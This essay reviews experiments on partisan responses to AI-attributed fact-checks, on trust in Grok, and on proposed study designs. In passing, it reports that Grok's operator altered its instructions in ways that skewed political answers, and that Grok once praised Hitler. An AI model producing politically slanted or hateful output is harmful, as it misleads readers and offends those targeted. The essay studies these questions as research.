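Republicans tend to distrust professional fact-checkers. In a 2019 poll, 70% said fact-checkers favour one side. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tested whether Republicans respond better to AI. In September 2025, 1,450 Republicans scrolled through 17 posts on an imitation of Facebook. Each post endorsed something Trump had really said, and 12 of the 17 statements were false. The posts randomly carried a fact-check attributed to fact-checkers, to other users or to AI, or no fact-check. Participants could react to, share or comment on the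 posts.

Without a label, participants engaged with 57.5% of the false posts. A label from fact-checkers lowered this by 1.0 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A label from other users lowered it by 2.1 points, and one from AI by 2.3, which is 1.3 points more than the fact-checkers' label. Hegemann had predicted the opposite when registering the study, which makes it less likely that she went looking for this result. In some of her further checks, labels from other users no longer did better than those from fact-checkers, but labels from AI still did.

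The labels also helped people distinguish true posts from false ones. Without labels, engagement was 1.5 points higher for true posts than for false ones, and labels of any kind widened the gap to 4.4 points. But the effects are small. For every 1,000 views of a false post, an AI label would prevent about 23 reactions, shares or comments, 13 more than a label from fact-checkers.

Engagement also measures belief only roughly. People can engage with a false post by commenting "this is wrong", or believe it and scroll past. The main analysis leaves out 241 people who never engaged with anything. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment did not include a question about this. The label mentioned only AI in general, so the result is weak evidence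 of how Democrats, or Republicans who dislike Musk, would respond to Grok.

### When the label is only "AI" or "human"

Three other studies compared AI with human fact-checkers without focusing on one party, and at first they seem to disagree.

In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury ran three online experiments with 3,978 people. They attributed fact-checks to humans, to AI that had written them, or to AI that had found ones written by humans. Reading a fact-check still helped people tell true from false when they knew about the AI's role, even if they hadn't viewed AI positively beforehand. In some cases, knowing about it also made Republicans see the fact-check as less politically biased, which fits Hegemann's explanation.

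In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) showed 480 people corrections on health or social topics from a human, an AI or the two working together. People thought the AI's corrections were of lower quality and had more negative attitudes towards them. Adding a human reversed the effect on perceived quality.

In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied why people trust or distrust an automated fact-checker. Their 291 participants saw a human or an AI flag misinformation by checking evidence, by looking for typical features of fake news, or without any explanation. Trust depended on which of two common beliefs the display brought to mind: that machines are more objective and precise than people, or that they lack human judgement. The evidence-based display was easier to understand but more likely to make people think that machines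 lack judgement. An operator who shows how a chatbot reached its verdict may therefore help readers understand it but lose some of their trust.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues asked what people thought of a fact-check, while Chae and Tewksbury measured whether it helped them tell true claims from false ones. A reader can think poorly of a correction and still learn from it. People in Rand's conspiracy experiment, for example, rated the AI as biased but still changed their minds. The human alternative in Hegemann's study was also a group that many Republicans already distrust, so the comparison favored AI.

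DeVerna and colleagues compared fact-checks actually written by an AI and by humans, so the texts differed in accuracy and wording as well as in source. When only the label changes, people seem to learn almost as much from a fact-check attributed to an AI as from one attributed to a human. Naming a particular chatbot can have a larger effect, because readers may know who owns it.

### When distrusting a name is reasonable

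A chatbot's name should affect how far readers trust it if the name indicates something about its accuracy that the text does not. Grok's name is somewhat informative, because its operator has changed its instructions in ways that affected its political answers. Readers who know this have good reason to trust Grok less on subjects its owner cares about.

That reason applies equally to Republicans and Democrats, because an instruction that makes Grok less accurate does so for every reader. A verdict against the operator's interest deserves extra weight, so a Democrat who thinks Grok leans right should find it especially convincing when Grok calls a Republican senator's post false. A Democrat who discounts that verdict too is reacting to Grok's name rather than to any bias.

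People in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment seem to have made roughly this mistake. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion even after the researchers accounted for whether the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. Republicans who supported rent control, for example, were told that ChatGPT leaned left and then given its argument against rent control. A left-leaning source has little reason to oppose rent control, so the warning should have made the argument more credible.

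The warnings still gave participants a fair reason for some doubt, because they were true statements about who might influence the chatbot and most participants could not check the economics themselves. But Democrats and Republicans distrusted the same model for opposite reasons, even though it argued for the economists' view in every conversation. If the economists are right, the doubt left both groups less accurate. The experiment can't show whether the same warnings would protect people from a chatbot that was wrong, because nobody talked to one.

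Partisans can also reasonably differ in how much they trust a chatbot. On Scaling Laws, Rand gave the example of a man in a tinfoil hat who says aliens abducted him. It is more reasonable to conclude that he is unreliable than that aliens exist. Similarly, readers can reasonably trust a chatbot less when it contradicts something they have good reason to believe.

Suppose two readers think a chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. The chatbot then calls a claim false. Before that, the first reader was 95% sure that the claim was true, and the second was 95% sure that it was false. By Bayes' rule, the first should now think there is a 22% chance that the chatbot is good, and the second should think there is a 63% chance. The first reader should still be 89% sure that the claim is true. If the two belong to different parties,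 they now disagree about the chatbot along party lines after a single verdict.

Whether the first reader is right to distrust the chatbot depends on why she was 95% sure. If she attended the event, she has learned something about the chatbot's reliability. If she was sure only because the claim flattered her party, she has used a prejudice to discredit a source that might have corrected it. The same applies to a Republican who distrusts any fact-checker that flags Republicans more often than Democrats. Politically balanced groups of raters and Community Notes also flag Republicans more often, so that alone isn't good evidence of bias.

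A chatbot's political reputation may not match its answers either. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall describes a study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Americans judged leading models' answers to contentious political questions. They considered Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, and even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all of them. A Democrat who distrusted Grok that summer because it seemed right-wing would have been relying on its owner's image rather than its answers, at least on those questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) adds that users trusted many models more when the models were instructed to be more neutral.

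Other comparisons disagree about how much Grok differs from its rivals. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok judged polarising statements much as its rivals did. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which gave seven chatbots quizzes meant to place people on a partisan scale, calls Grok a "noticeable exception". xAI's encyclopedia has a clearer slant. According to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, its biographies of nine in ten Republican politicians read as if they had a more conservative author than the Wikipedia versions. But it did not favour Republicans more in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, so the slant seems to follow ideology more than his spending.

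Readers' impressions of Grok's politics can also go out of date quickly when a new version replaces an old one. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how two versions of Grok discussed abortion with a user who claimed to be strongly liberal. Among the answers that took a position, the average score on the audit's scale was 9.2 for Grok 3 and 4.4 for Grok 4.3. The difference is large, although the averages come from only 34 and 44 answers because both versions answered less than a third of the time.

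All of these studies concern political slant rather than error. In the sample that fact-checkers rated for Renault and colleagues, Grok's and Perplexity's accounts did about equally well, so there is no reason there to trust Grok more than Perplexity, or much less, on an ordinary post.

### Data that would separate party from accuracy

The split over Grok shows that at least one party gives its fact-checks the wrong weight, unless Republicans and Democrats have different evidence about how accurate it is. The split doesn't show which party is wrong, or whether both are. Based on Grok's estimated accuracy, a reader who had no opinion about a post should be between 67% and 82% confident that it is true after Grok rates it "true". If Republicans ended up at 90% and Democrats at 60%, Republicans would be trusting Grok too much and Democrats too little.

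A better experiment would show readers both correct and incorrect verdicts from Grok, each with or without Grok's name, on claims that help Republicans, Democrats or neither. It would then compare the changes in belief with Grok's measured accuracy on claims of the same kind. The two explanations predict different results. The second row assumes that Grok leans to the right.

| What researchers would compare | If trust follows accuracy | If trust follows party |
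|---|---|---|
| Named Grok and an equally accurate chatbot with no political reputation | Both parties give the two equal weight | Republicans give Grok more weight, Democrats less |
| Grok's verdicts for and against Republican claims | Both parties give more weight to verdicts against them | Each party gives more weight to verdicts that help its side |
| Trust before and after people see Grok's record | The parties move closer together | The gap stays about the same |
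| Reliance on Grok after news of interference | Both parties rely on it less for the subjects affected | Mainly Democrats rely on it less |

The third comparison would also account for reasonable disagreement, where two people distrust a chatbot to different degrees because they have seen different evidence. Their views should converge once they see the same record. If they don't, differences in what the two people knew can't fully explain the disagreement.

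Existing data could help with the fourth. The requests that Renault and colleagues collected run from February to September 2025, so they cover the changes to Grok's instructions in May and July. Weekly counts for each party would show whether Republicans or Democrats asked Grok less often after those changes. A host of Scaling Laws observed that people kept using Grok as a fact-checker, in growing numbers, after it praised Hitler in July. But xAI opened tagging to all users in August, so the total could have risen even while some people were losing trust.

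Researchers should also decide in advance which party comparisons to make, because such differences are easy to find by chance. In *Althea* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted verification, one version of the tool seemed to affect accuracy differently depending on people's politics, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The table's comparisons also need a current measure of how often Grok is wrong about each party's claims, which nobody seems to have published.
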